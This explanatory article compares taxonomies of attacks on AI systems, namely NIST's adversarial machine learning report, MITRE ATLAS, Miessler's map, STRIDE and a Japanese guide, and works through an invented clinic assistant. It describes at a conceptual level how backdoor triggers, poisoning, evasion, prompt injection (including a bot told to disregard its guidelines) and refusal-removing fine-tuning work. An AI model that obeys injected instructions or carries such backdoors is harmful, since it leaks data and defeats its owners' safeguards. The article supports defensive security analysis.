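# Attack-surface taxonomies for AI systems: language, speech and vision components

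## What is an attack surface, and what are the components of an AI system?

An attack-surface taxonomy lists the places where someone can attack a system and classifies the attacks that enter there. Security engineers made early ones for operating systems and server software. Researchers now also make them for AI systems: the language models behind chatbots, speech-to-text software, software that interprets camera images, and products that combine all three.

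AI systems need their own attack-surface maps because they can fail in ways that ordinary software does not. Most current AI rests on machine learning, in which a training procedure adjusts a model's parameters, often billions of numbers, until the model does well on example data. Nobody writes the resulting rules by hand. An attacker can search for inputs on which those rules give absurd results, or can tamper with the training examples. The study of such attacks is called adversarial machine learning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024.

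### Surfaces, vectors, assets and threat models

A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can put something into the system, take something out of it or change it. The definitions of *attack surface* in NIST's public glossary are similar, but they place these points on the boundary of a system, one of its components or its environment. For example, both a hospital network and a single microphone in it have attack surfaces.

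An asset is anything the defender does not want to lose. CISA's *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), a glossary from the US cybersecurity agency, defines the term broadly enough to include staff and equipment as well as software. For an AI system, the list of assets should also include the training data and the model's parameters.

An attack vector is a path or means of gaining access to a computer or network server, according to the international standard ISO/IEC 27032, whose definition is reproduced on the IADC Lexicon's *Attack Vector* page. This definition does not fit every attack on AI. For example, someone who holds an altered road sign in front of a car's camera never gains access to the car's computer. Writers on AI often use the term more loosely, for any way of delivering an attack.

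A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. NIST defines *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that models both the attacking and the defending side. The extent of an attack surface depends on the threat model. For an attacker standing in the room, the surface includes the microphone. It includes the training recordings only if the attacker can access them, for example as an employee of the firm that labels them.

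### Where the idea comes from

Michael Howard, a security engineer at Microsoft, introduced the notion informally for Windows in the early 2000s. He listed 17 features that offered likely opportunities of attack, among them open network sockets and enabled guest accounts, and gave each a weight for how likely attackers were to use it. His score, the Relative Attack Surface Quotient, was a weighted count:

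RASQ = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + … + w₁₇n₁₇

Here n is the number of instances of a feature on a running machine and w is the feature's weight. Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, expanded the list to 20 features and compared versions of Windows. Turning on Microsoft's web server raised the score of Windows NT 4.0 dramatically and that of Windows Server 2003 only a little. The results agreed with what people already believed about the relative security of these versions, but this is weak evidence for the method because the same experts had set the weights.

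Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, report what happened when they tried the method on four versions of Linux: they found no systematic way to choose weights and had to treat all 14 of their features alike. Their replacement starts from the movement of data. A system's entry points are the methods (routines in its code) through which data comes in from outside, and its exit points are the methods through which data goes out. The attack surface is then the set of methods, channels and data items that an attacker can use. Each of these contributes according to a ratio:

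contribution = damage potential ÷ effort

A method that runs with administrator privileges counts for more because it can do more damage. Manadhata and Wing total the contributions of methods, channels and data separately, and compare two similar systems on each total.

Two of their points apply directly to AI. First, an attacker can send data indirectly, by writing to a file that the system reads later. Attacks on language models through web pages and emails work the same way. Second, a large attack surface is likely to make any existing vulnerabilities easier to exploit and more harmful, but it does not imply that there are many of them. An entry point is part of the surface whether or not it is vulnerable, a distinction that writers on AI sometimes lose. *A Survey on Offensive AI Within Cybersecurity* (Girhepuje, Verma and Raina, 2024) defines the AI attack surface as all the possible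 entry points, then adds that it includes all exploitable vulnerabilities.

Adding up entry points to measure an attack surface works less well for AI systems. Howard and colleagues define a vulnerability as a difference between what a system does and what its designers intended. Their example is a program that should reject any input longer than 512 characters but, because a programmer forgot the check, runs code hidden in the excess. That intention fits in one line, but nobody can write an equivalent line for "recognises a stop sign", which is why engineers train a model to do it. Hostile pictures also enter a camera through the same channel and with the same privileges as innocent ones, so a count of entry points is the same for a robust image classifier and a fragile one. Taxonomies of attacks on AI therefore list the entry points and classify what comes through them, but seldom try to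 calculate a total.

### Three meanings of "component"

A map needs parts to put labels on, and here the literature is untidy. Authors use "component" in three senses, often without saying which.

In one sense, a component is a function tied to a modality, the kind of data it handles, as with the speech, vision and language components. Surveys of only speech recognition or only computer vision implicitly use this division. Vassilev and colleagues list image, text, audio, video and cybersecurity data as the common modalities, but state that their taxonomy of attacks on predictive models is independent of modality.

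"Component" can also mean a stage within one of those functions. A speech recogniser, for example, captures sound, extracts acoustic features from it, and decodes the features into words, and an attack may exploit any of these steps. Taxonomies specific to speech or vision use this meaning when they classify attacks by the processing stage they exploit.

In the remaining, engineering sense, a component is a part of the wider system, such as a data store, a model, a tool or an agent (a language model that acts through tools such as email or a browser). Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, treat the whole AI model as one component alongside sensors, storage and other software. They divide the AI threat landscape into learned models, specialised data, software infrastructure, run-time environments and hardware. Girhepuje and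 colleagues divide the attack surface into assistants, agents, tools, models, storage and prompts, a division they credit to the LangChain software framework. Recent taxonomies of attacks on agents also use this sense. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) records a "target component" for each attack, meaning a part of the agent's machinery. Vassilev and colleagues use a similar sense, but they count the processes of training and deployment as components of an AI system, along with the data, the model and the surrounding software.

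Some authors treat components both as parts of the wider system and as stages in a pipeline. Gadepally, Goodwin and colleagues (2019), in *AI Enabling Technologies*, a survey from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, describe an AI system as a chain from sensors through data conditioning and algorithms to human users. They also treat this chain as a pipeline and consider where along it an attack occurs.

The confusion causes practical problems. For example, three analysts might each correctly file the same attack, a command hidden in a recording, under a different category (speech, feature extraction or external input), so combining their lists would count it three times.

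### An example system: the clinic intake assistant

An invented example shows the three senses side by side. A clinic installs an intake assistant at its front desk to greet patients, find out why they have come and pass the details to staff. It has five parts: a microphone with a speech recogniser, a camera with software that reads documents, a language model, a records search and a messaging tool. Data moves through them as follows.

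1. The patient speaks. The microphone turns the sound into a digital signal, and the speech recogniser turns the signal into a written transcript.
2. The patient holds a referral letter or an insurance card up to the camera. The document reader finds the text in the image and transcribes it.
3. The language model receives the transcript and the document text, together with standing instructions from the clinic.
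4. The language model sends a query to the records search, which returns passages from the clinic's patient files. These join the text that the model already has.
5. The language model writes a summary of the visit, or a question for the patient, and hands it to the messaging tool, which delivers it to a nurse's screen or the patient's phone.

The language model receives only text. Other parts of the system convert the sound and the picture into text, which reaches the model in one sequence with the clinic's instructions and the retrieved records. The speech recogniser counts as a component because of its function, acoustic feature extraction because it is a stage of processing, and the records search because it is part of the wider system, though it has no modality of its own.

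### The main kinds of attack

Evasion changes the input to a finished model so that the model gets it wrong. Write f for the model, θ for its parameters, x for the original input and δ for a small change. The attacker looks for a δ such that

f(x + δ, θ) ≠ f(x, θ)

and the altered input x + δ is an adversarial example. In a well-known case that Smith and Ingram reproduce, a photograph of a school bus with a faint layer of noise over it comes out as "ostrich".

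Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself so that the finished model misbehaves. For example, someone who relabels harmless files as malicious in a virus scanner's training set changes the boundary the scanner learns between harmless and malicious files.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model through poisoning and activates with a chosen trigger. Smith and Ingram give the example of a road-sign classifier that works normally, except that it reads a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed limit. To a bystander this looks like evasion, in which the attacker alters the model's input, and Vassilev and colleagues list stop signs misread as speed limits among the known results of such attacks on vision systems. A photograph of the sign cannot show which attack took place, because that depends on whether someone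 tampered with the model's training.

Privacy attacks extract information that the system should keep confidential. In membership inference, the attacker submits a record, such as one patient's test results, and checks whether the model's confidence is unusually high, which suggests that the record was in the training data. In model extraction, the attacker learns the model's parameters or copies its behaviour, usually by querying it. Girhepuje and colleagues describe an attack that exploits a network's response time and led to a substitute within 5% of the original's test accuracy. NIST classifies extraction as a privacy attack, though the owner's loss is closer to that of a trade secret.

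Availability attacks keep legitimate users from getting timely service. An energy-latency attack, for instance, feeds a model inputs that make it use far more time and power than usual.

Prompt injection is text or other content that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. Girhepuje and colleagues describe a Twitter bot that replied to posts about cars with tyre advertisements, until users found they could tell it to disregard its guidelines. The injection is indirect when it arrives in material the model reads rather than from the user. Smith and Ingram cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, through which documents supplied to guide the model could lead to a data leak.

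These names are useful as a vocabulary but make a poor classification. "Poisoning" refers to what the attacker tampers with, while "privacy" and "availability" refer to what the victim loses, so a poisoning attack that ruins a model for everyone is also an availability attack.

Researchers also classify attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data, and can calculate which change to an input will do the most damage. Few real attackers know this much, but Vassilev and colleagues justify the assumption as a way to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing about the system and can at most send queries and see the answers. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, for example of the architecture but not the parameters.

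The grades are harder to apply when attacks transfer, meaning that an attack built against one model also works on another. Girhepuje and colleagues describe character strings that researchers constructed automatically, mainly against open-source language models, and that then worked on closed chatbots such as ChatGPT. The attacker had full knowledge of one model and almost none of the other. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) addresses this by classifying attackers by their access when the attack runs, regardless of what they had while developing it. One of its threat models is an outsider who cannot talk to the agent but can plant data where the agent may pick it up. Smith and Ingram object to the academic grades on the grounds that an intruder who already has access to the machines often finds it easier to tamper with the AI directly than to compute a clever input.

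### What a good classification should do

*A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* (Howard and Longstaff, 1998) gives the six criteria usually used to judge a taxonomy in computer security. (This is John D. Howard of Sandia National Laboratories, not Microsoft's Michael Howard.) Categories should be mutually exclusive, so that no attack belongs in two of them, and exhaustive, so that every attack belongs somewhere. They should be unambiguous and repeatable, so that different people, or the same person on different occasions, put an attack in the same category. They should also be natural enough for people in the field to accept, and useful, which the paper takes to mean that they give insight into the field. Defenders will want more specific help with deciding what to fix or test first.

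These requirements conflict. Howard and Longstaff examined a list of 24 attack terms and found that some of the terms overlapped, since a virus may contain a logic bomb and real attackers combine methods. A complete list, if anyone could write one, would be too long to use. Sorting attacks by result into corruption, leakage and denial of service covers nearly all of them but gives the defender very little information. Howard and Longstaff concluded that a taxonomy approximates reality and that even a satisfactory one will fall short on some of the six requirements.

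AI taxonomies differ in how they treat overlapping categories. Gadepally and colleagues, who sort attacks by the adversary's access, agenda and point in the pipeline, acknowledge that these dimensions are related and offer them as guidelines. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, groups attackers' goals into "enablers", which give the attacker further leverage, and "outcomes", which do the damage. Subverting the system's integrity can be either, so the analyst has to know what it leads to before classifying it.

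Truong-Le and colleagues use a stricter scheme, assigning each of 284 attacks to exactly one of eight classes according to its decisive mechanism. They record the entry point, the attacker's objective and the impact separately. Malicious instructions therefore count as one kind of attack whether they arrive by web page, email or document, while two attacks in the same file count as different if one works by manipulating the model and the other by running code. Coders worked independently, and a resolver settled disagreements. This gives every attack a single label, but it does not show that a new pair of coders would choose the same one. Making the classes exclusive also reduced coverage. Truong-Le and colleagues left out adversarial examples that lead to no action by an agent, so a doctored image that only fools a classifier fits none of the eight classes.

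## How do the general taxonomies sort attacks?

A general taxonomy has to cover attacks on any AI system, whether it processes text, speech or images, so it needs to sort first by something other than the type of input. There is no agreed property for this. NIST sorts by the type of AI and then by the attacker's goal. ATLAS, a catalogue from the US non-profit organisation MITRE, sorts by the steps an attacker takes. Daniel Miessler's AI Attack Surface Map starts from the parts of the system, the STRIDE method from the kind of security failure, and a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute from the attacker's technical method. The choice determines which attacks are grouped together and which differences between them are lost.

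### NIST: the type of AI, then the goal

Vassilev and colleagues first divide AI systems into predictive and generative ones in the March 2025 edition of the NIST report (AI 100-2 E2025). A predictive system assigns its input to a category, as a spam filter does with junk email, or estimates a number. A generative system produces new text, images or other content that resembles its training data. Most industrial applications were still predictive when the report came out.

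The division between predictive and generative AI is not always clear. A generative model can do a predictive job, such as judging whether a customer's review is favourable. A speech recogniser produces text, yet the report discusses attacks on speech recognition under predictive AI. In the invented clinic assistant, the speech recogniser and the document reader would therefore count as predictive and the language model as generative. An analyst would need both halves of the taxonomy to cover the whole assistant.

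For predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack by its stage (training or deployment) and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Two of the three goals, availability breakdown and privacy compromise, correspond to the availability and privacy attacks of the previous section. The third is integrity violation, in which the system makes the predictions the attacker wants instead of working as intended.

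Attacks on generative AI can have a fourth goal, misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on the system's output. It differs from an integrity violation in who is harmed. Someone who tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon is usually its user and wants the answer, so the harm falls on the owner and the public. Vassilev and colleagues do not subdivide misuse by type of harm, because the techniques for getting past restrictions are much the same across models and harms.

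### What the attacker controls

The report becomes more useful to a defender when it connects each goal to what the attacker must control to reach it. For predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues name six capabilities:

- Training data control: the attacker can insert or modify some of the training examples.
- Model control: the attacker can change the model's parameters, for instance by sending false updates when many participants train one model together (federated learning).
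- Testing data control: the attacker can alter the inputs that the finished model receives.
- Label limit: the attacker can supply training examples but cannot choose their labels.
- Source code control: the attacker can change the training program or a library that it uses, such as a random number generator.
- Query access: the attacker can send inputs to the model and see its answers.

The label limit is a restriction on the attacker, unlike the other five, which are powers. It separates ordinary poisoning from "clean-label" poisoning, which is harder to carry out but often more realistic. For example, anyone can submit a file to some services that collect malicious software, but antivirus programs or other outside methods then label it.

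An attacker's goal and capabilities together define a class of attack. An attacker who wants to violate integrity and controls testing data can attempt evasion. One who wants to disrupt availability but has only query access can attempt an energy-latency attack. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a trigger in the training data and later adds it to an input. According to Vassilev and colleagues, no other attacks in the literature require control of both training and testing data. They also mention that a company that trains models for others can insert a backdoor through the source code.

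For generative AI the list shrinks to four capabilities: training data control, model control, query access and a new one, resource control. An attacker with resource control can modify documents, web pages or other material that the model will read while it runs, which is what makes indirect prompt injection possible. Whether a prompting attack is direct or indirect depends on who carries it out. A direct attack comes from the system's main user. An indirect injection comes from a third party, and in many cases the main user is the victim. If a patient writes hidden instructions into his own referral letter and shows it to the clinic's camera, the attack is direct on this definition. If someone else adds the same instructions without his knowledge, it is indirect, even though the page is identical.

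The remaining dimension is the attacker's knowledge, graded as white-box, grey-box or black-box. Within black-box evasion, the report also distinguishes attackers who see the model's confidence scores from those who see only its final answer. Seeing only the answer makes an adversarial example harder to find, though recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The definition of a white-box attacker also covers one who knows which defences are in place and designs the attack around them.

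### The numbered index

The 2025 edition begins with an index that gives each attack an identifier, such as NISTAML.02 for integrity violations and NISTAML.022 for evasion. The index is convenient for readers, and it also shows how coherent the scheme is, because numbering attacks requires deciding when two of them are the same.

It has 36 entries but only 23 different attack numbers. Direct prompt injection (.018) appears under four headings: availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. Indirect prompt injection (.015) appears under three of them. The digits therefore give only a rough idea of the attack's goal. A number starting with 01 should mean an attack on availability, but clean-label poisoning (.012) is also listed under integrity.

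The fifth heading, supply chain attacks (.05), groups attacks by how they arrive, while the other four group them by the attacker's goal. Supply chain attacks typically arrive in a model or part of a model from an outside supplier, and an attacker can use that route for almost any purpose.

The index seems to contain some mistakes. It lists "Training Data Attacks" (.037) under privacy, but the passage with that number describes poisoning during training. It omits .016 (attacks on availability by indirect injection) and .017 (injected instructions that waste the model's time), which both appear in the body of the report. It lists only prompt injection under misuse, although the text describes a poisoned model in which a secret phrase removes the safety restrictions. In June 2025, Vassilev and colleagues acknowledged an error on the first page of the index. These problems have little effect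 on the underlying scheme, but anyone who builds software on the numbers should check them against the text.

### "Independent of modality"

Vassilev and colleagues state that their predictive taxonomy is independent of modality, which is correct as a claim about definitions. An attacker with testing data control may alter pixels, sound samples or words, and if the model then gets its answer wrong, the attack is evasion in every case. A bank that checks its customers' faces and voices, for example, can therefore use one vocabulary for attacks on both.

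Modality does affect how an attack works, and the report itself has plenty of evidence of this. An image is a grid of numbers, each of which can change by a tiny amount. The attacker can calculate the gradient, the direction of change that does the most harm to the model's answer, and take small steps along it. Sound and video are continuous in the same way. Text is not continuous, because no word lies a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". A replacement word should also leave the meaning of the sentence intact. Program files and network traffic have further constraints. An altered program, for example, still has to run. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies of network security in which methods taken from continuous data produced inputs that were impossible in practice.

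The report's taxonomy is independent of modality, but the report covers some modalities in more detail than others. In its list of common modalities, the entry on images cites four works. It explains why gradient methods suit images, notes that researchers invented backdoor poisoning on them, and extends the category to radar, infrared and laser-scanner data. The entry on text also cites four works and reports that researchers have proposed every class of attack for text models. The entry on audio is a single sentence with one reference, stating that audio systems and text generated from audio signals "have also been attacked".

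The report mentions audio in a few other places. Its part on evasion describes how Carlini and Wagner made recordings that sounded very similar to an existing one but that a speech recogniser transcribed as any text they chose. Its part on backdoors describes how Shi and colleagues planted a backdoor that responds to an unnoticeable sound added to live speech. Both attacks are important, but each gets only a sentence or two. The report's list of fields in which researchers have studied poisoning extensively includes computer security, vision, language and tabular data, but not speech.

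Like NIST's taxonomy, *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), the Japan AI Safety Institute's guide, has little on audio. It tabulates attacks found in the literature by modality and type of model. Audio appears once, for property inference, in which an attacker works out general facts about the training data, such as what proportion of it comes from one group of people. The row for evasion lists only images and text. Kiribuchi and colleagues warn that their table summarises published experiments and does not show the limits of the attacks. The thin coverage of audio therefore reflects which papers they collected and is not evidence that speech systems are hard to attack.

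### From the 2019 draft to the 2026 draft

NIST has been working on this taxonomy for seven years. *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019) was the first draft, published in October 2019 as IR 8269. Four of its five authors worked at MITRE, which runs ATLAS. NIST took comments until January 2020 and replaced the draft in March 2023 with a new one, AI 100-2, whose only authors at that point were Vassilev and Alina Oprea of Northeastern University.

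NIST published the finished version in January 2024 as voluntary guidelines. For the 2025 edition, it restructured the part on generative AI to reflect recent developments and how businesses were using the technology, and added the index. In a talk that spring, *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, Vassilev (2025) described the report as a standard that NIST maintains annually, but the gaps between editions have been longer than a year, and the field can change a lot in that time. The 2025 report had only a short section on agents, which described security research on them as being at an early stage, and its index had no entry for them.

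The next edition gives them an index of their own. Vassilev and colleagues published it as a draft on 9 November 2026 under a new number, SP 2400-102 E2026, and it is open for comment until 18 December. In the bulletin announcing the draft, NIST (2026) described it as focused on attacks on agentic systems and the defences against them. NIST now writes "SI", short for "super intelligence", where its earlier reports had "AI", but the subject is not limited to machines cleverer than people.

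The new draft's abstract lists the same main dimensions as the 2025 abstract: type of machine-learning method, stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. Modality is not among them. NIST responded to a new kind of system by adding an index for it, as it did earlier when it split generative from predictive AI. A similar index for speech or vision would fit the report's format, but NIST has not announced one.

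### ATLAS: tactics and techniques

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its catalogue of the methods that intruders use against ordinary computer systems. Kiribuchi and colleagues explain that ATLAS has a hierarchy of tactics, which are the attacker's goals, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. For example, the tactic of exfiltration means getting information out of the target. One technique for it is querying the model (AML.T0024), which has membership inference (AML.T0024.000) as a sub-technique.

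"Goal" therefore means something different in ATLAS than in the NIST report. Vassilev and colleagues use it for the purpose of the whole attack, while an ATLAS tactic may be only one step in an operation that usually needs several. This difference shows in how Kiribuchi and colleagues match their own categories to ATLAS. Evasion, one type of attack in their guide, corresponds to three techniques: crafting adversarial data, evading the model, and eroding the model's integrity. Crafting adversarial data also corresponds to energy-latency attacks, since a doctored input may be meant to mislead a model or to use up its computing resources.

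This suits people investigating break-ins, who usually find traces of one step and want to know what came before it and what is likely to come next. A label such as "integrity violation" doesn't help them much. ATLAS also includes steps that have more to do with people than with statistics, such as getting someone to open an unsafe model file. NIST's report mostly leaves these to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies.

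Kiribuchi and colleagues praise ATLAS for tying its techniques to documented cases, though these include demonstrations as well as real attacks. Vassilev and colleagues draw on several of them. In one, the security company Palo Alto Networks reported attacks that evaded a detector of malicious network traffic. In another, researchers trained their own copy of Proofpoint's email filter and used what they learned to get past the real one. Both were demonstrations, and Vassilev and colleagues note that neither led to attacks in the wild. Another case was a real attack in which someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of a ransomware family to the VirusTotal service so that it would misclassify that ransomware.

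Neither level of ATLAS sorts attacks by modality. The technique "Evade ML Model", for example, covers both a sticker on a road sign and noise in a recording, so a defender has to look at the individual cases to tell them apart.

### Miessler's map and STRIDE

Daniel Miessler, a security researcher and writer, published his AI Attack Surface Map in 2023, when many people who worried about attacks on AI thought mainly about chatbots giving forbidden answers. He made it largely to show that the language model is only one part of the attack surface. The map divides that surface into five parts: assistants, agents, tools, models and storage. An assistant is the product that works for a person and knows a good deal about them. Agents carry out tasks for the assistant, tools are the functions and services that agents call, and storage holds the documents and other data that the system looks up.

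This scheme is the closest of those here to a literal attack surface, because it sorts attacks by where they happen before why. An engineer at the clinic could find the messaging tool, the patient records and the language model in the list quite quickly, but the microphone and the camera have no obvious place in it. The speech recogniser and the document reader are both models, so they fall into the same category as the language model, although an attacker would reach them by completely different means.

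Attacks that move between parts are also hard to place on a map of parts. Suppose a stranger gets a false note into the patient files, the language model follows an instruction in it, and the messaging tool sends a patient's details to the wrong phone. The attack enters through storage, takes effect in the model and does its damage through a tool. The map includes all three places, but deciding which one to file the attack under requires a separate rule.

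STRIDE is older than any of the AI taxonomies. Microsoft engineers devised it in the late 1990s to help programmers think of threats to ordinary software, and its name is an acronym for six of them: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Each threat violates a property the system should have. For instance, tampering violates integrity, and spoofing violates authentication, the assurance that people are who they claim to be. An analyst diagrams the system and asks which of the six threats could occur in each part and each data flow.

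Many of STRIDE's categories apply easily to AI. Poisoning is tampering with training data or with a model. Membership inference and model extraction are information disclosure, and an energy-latency attack is denial of service. A prompt injection that makes an agent use the messaging tool on a stranger's behalf is elevation of privilege, because it lets the stranger do something he had no right to do. STRIDE also includes repudiation, which NIST's goals lack. Repudiation means that someone can deny an action because there is no reliable record of it, which is a practical problem when an agent acts on text from many sources.

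STRIDE fits evasion attacks badly. If somebody puts stickers on a stop sign, a car's camera still records the sign accurately and the data reach the model unaltered. An analyst can call this tampering with the sign or, if the altered image is of a face, spoofing. Both are reasonable, so two analysts may choose differently. STRIDE works best where a designer can say exactly what a correct input is, which is not the case for an image classifier.

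### The objection from Japan

The schemes so far begin with purposes, steps, parts or failures, but Kiribuchi and colleagues think a practitioner is better off beginning with the technical method. They mainly criticize NIST's report. They say they respect it, and they rely on its survey of more than 400 references, but they find its taxonomy hard to use because many methods appear more than once, under different types of AI and different goals.

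They give the example of model poisoning, which has three identifiers: .011 for attacks meant to disrupt availability, .026 for attacks meant to violate integrity, and .051 for poisoned models that come through the supply chain. Their second example is the pair of entries for indirect prompt injection (.015) and "misaligned outputs" (.027), which describe the same attacks in terms of different goals.

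The first example is sound. Tampering with a model's parameters is the same sort of attack in all three cases, and someone who searches for one number will miss the other two. The numbering is also inconsistent. Data poisoning keeps a single number (.013) under both availability and integrity, and prompt injection keeps one under four headings, while only model poisoning gets a new number each time.

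In the other example, .027 is part of .015 rather than strictly identical to it. In the body of the report, .027 is the number of the section on integrity attacks within the chapter on indirect prompt injection. It covers injections that make a model give false summaries, hide sources or carry out a different task from the one the user asked for. But the index lists both entries at the same level under integrity and doesn't show that one contains the other, so a reader could reasonably take them for separate attacks.

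Kiribuchi and colleagues propose eleven types of attack instead, with letters from A to K:

- A: model extraction
- B: gathering information about the training data, with six subtypes that include membership inference and property inference
- C: model poisoning
- D: data poisoning
- E: evasion
- F: energy-latency attacks
- G: prompt stealing, which recovers the prompt behind an AI-generated image
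- H: prompt injection
- I: code injection, in which a model file carries malicious program code
- J: adversarial fine-tuning, which uses further training to remove safeguards or draw out training data
- K: Rowhammer, which disturbs a computer's memory chips to read or corrupt a model

They collected descriptions of attacks from earlier frameworks and recent papers, located each one on a diagram of a typical AI system, and grouped similar attacks into these categories. They list eleven impacts separately, from leakage of the model to wasted computation, and use arrows to connect attacks with impacts. Because they separate attacks from impacts, they write "prompt injection", which describes what the attacker does, and avoid "jailbreak", which describes what the attacker gains by it.

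The list is much easier to grasp than NIST's index, and its separation of attacks from impacts is a clear improvement for looking up a method. But it is less purely a list of methods than Kiribuchi and colleagues suggest. Type B is defined by what the attacker wants to learn, and its subtypes use quite different techniques. "Prompt stealing" is named after what is stolen. Kiribuchi and colleagues concede part of this, explaining that they kept some established terms that barely describe the method because no better ones were in use.

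The Japanese guide still repeats attacks. Prompt injection has one entry in its list of attacks but appears under six of the eleven impacts in the table that connects impacts with attacks. Any scheme that records both what an attacker does and what results must repeat something, because one method can serve several purposes. Vassilev and colleagues give this reason for listing certain classes more than once in the NIST classification. The Japanese guide's separate cross-reference table is tidier, but a reader who starts from a feared consequence has to look in two places.

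The claim to broader coverage also needs some qualification. Kiribuchi and colleagues name code injection and adversarial fine-tuning as attacks that the NIST report does not cover. Neither has a numbered entry in the report's index to help readers find it. But the text does mention attacks that use fine-tuning to remove a model's refusals, which it calls fine-tuning circumvention, and it warns of suppliers who add malicious code to a model.

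### What can be said for sorting by goal

The best argument for NIST's approach is that attacks with the same method can require different responses. Data poisoning, Type D in the Japanese scheme, covers five NIST entries. One is poisoning that degrades a model for everybody. Vassilev and colleagues note that developers can usually detect this from ordinary performance measures, because accuracy drops sharply. Another is targeted poisoning, which changes the model's answers for only a few chosen inputs and leaves overall accuracy mostly unchanged. Vassilev and colleagues call it notoriously hard to defend against. Checking a new model's accuracy is a reasonable defense against the first threat but does very little against the second, and a scheme that puts both in one category does not show this difference.

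However, attacks with the same goal do not reliably share a defence. NIST lists both membership inference and model extraction under privacy. Differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a model's output can reveal about any single training record, protects against membership inference by definition. It offers no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the training data rather than the model.

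Vassilev gave more practical reasons for the index in his talk. With a number for each attack, people can cite one attack and its defences precisely, software companies can build tools that check whether a product complies, and universities can plan courses around the list. This is a fair argument for fine divisions, because a contract that requires protection against "data poisoning" leaves much more room for dispute than one that names .013 and .024. But inconsistent numbering does the most harm when people rely on the numbers as stable references. A compliance tool that tests for .011 but not .026 would pass a system that is open to the same method of attack.

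The Japanese scheme seems better for learning what attackers can do, and NIST's for recording what a particular organisation is worried about. The two are compatible, and Kiribuchi and colleagues' table matching their types to NIST's numbers makes it fairly easy to use both. The table covers every number in the index except the misplaced .037.

### One backdoor, five schemes

A single attack shows how the five schemes compare. Suppose the clinic's document reader also checks whether an insurance card is genuine, and its maker trained it on photographs from many suppliers. One supplier put a small blue dot on some pictures of forged cards and labelled them genuine. The finished model rejects ordinary forgeries but accepts any with a blue dot. The attack follows the pattern of BadNets, the first backdoor poisoning attack, which Gu and colleagues described in 2017.

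In NIST's taxonomy, this attack is an integrity violation against predictive AI, specifically backdoor poisoning. In ATLAS it is a series of steps: the training data arrive through a compromised supply chain, they contain poison, and the resulting model has a backdoor. On Miessler's map the attack belongs to the models rather than to storage, because storage there means the data that a running system looks up, and the system doesn't look up its training photographs. In STRIDE it is tampering, followed by spoofing when somebody shows the card and passes for an insured patient. In Kiribuchi and colleagues' taxonomy it is data poisoning, with a malfunctioning model as its impact.

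All five answers are right, so the table has three variations of the story to show which answers change with it. In the first, the supplier can choose the pictures but not their labels. In the second, the clinic downloads a finished model in which somebody has already planted the backdoor. In the third, the target is a system that identifies patients by voice, and a faint sound replaces the blue dot.

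| Scheme | Original case | Attacker cannot choose labels | Backdoor in a downloaded model | Voice check, with a sound as trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST (Vassilev and colleagues) | Backdoor poisoning (.023) | Clean-label backdoor (.021) | Supply-chain model poisoning (.051) | Backdoor poisoning (.023) |
| ATLAS | Supply chain compromise: data; poisoned training data; backdoored model | Same | Supply chain compromise: model; backdoored model | Same as original |
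| Miessler's map | Models | Models | Models | Models |
| STRIDE | Tampering, then spoofing | Same | Same | Same as original |
| Japan (Kiribuchi and colleagues) | Data poisoning (D) | Data poisoning (D) | Model poisoning (C) | Data poisoning (D) |

NIST's scheme is the most sensitive to what the attacker can do. It is the only one in which the attack's category changes when the attacker no longer controls the labels, which matters because clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples. When the backdoor comes in a downloaded model, the category also changes in ATLAS and the Japanese guide. That change is justified because the clinic would then have to vet the source of the model instead of the source of the photographs. The category stays the same in every case under Miessler's map and STRIDE.

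No scheme changes its label in the last column, although people at the front desk would find that attack much harder to notice. A receptionist might notice a blue dot on a card, but nobody would notice a sound designed to be inaudible against speech, which could come from a phone in someone's pocket. The defences may not carry over. Vassilev and colleagues report that most backdoor defences were designed for image classifiers and fixed-pattern triggers, and that some failed when researchers tried them on malware detectors. One method of checking a finished model for backdoors works on vision, speech, text and tabular data, but the defender must first train thousands of other models for comparison.

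## Where can a language model be attacked?

Researchers had a taxonomy for attacks on language software well before chatbots became popular. In the late 2010s the usual target was a text classifier, a model that sorts writing into a few categories, such as spam and ordinary email. The attacker controlled only the input, and researchers grouped attacks by whether they changed a character, a word or a sentence.

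### Characters, words and sentences

A character-level attack swaps, drops or adds letters, as when a spammer writes "fr3e" for "free". A word-level attack replaces words with near-synonyms, so that a hostile film review still reads as hostile but the classifier counts it as praise. A sentence-level attack rephrases a sentence or adds a new one. In a well-known example from 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a misleading sentence to passages in a reading test. The right answers stayed the same, but the average score of sixteen question-answering models fell from 75% to 36%.

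Distinguishing the levels helps a defender because attacks at different levels need different remedies. A spelling corrector undoes many character changes but leaves a fluent synonym in place. At every level, a human reader should still reach the same answer as before the change, because otherwise the attack doesn't demonstrate a weakness in the model.

Finding such changes is harder for text than for images. A model cannot calculate with words directly, so a program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. An attacker can calculate a gradient for these numbers, but text is not continuous, so a small step along the gradient almost always produces numbers that match no token.

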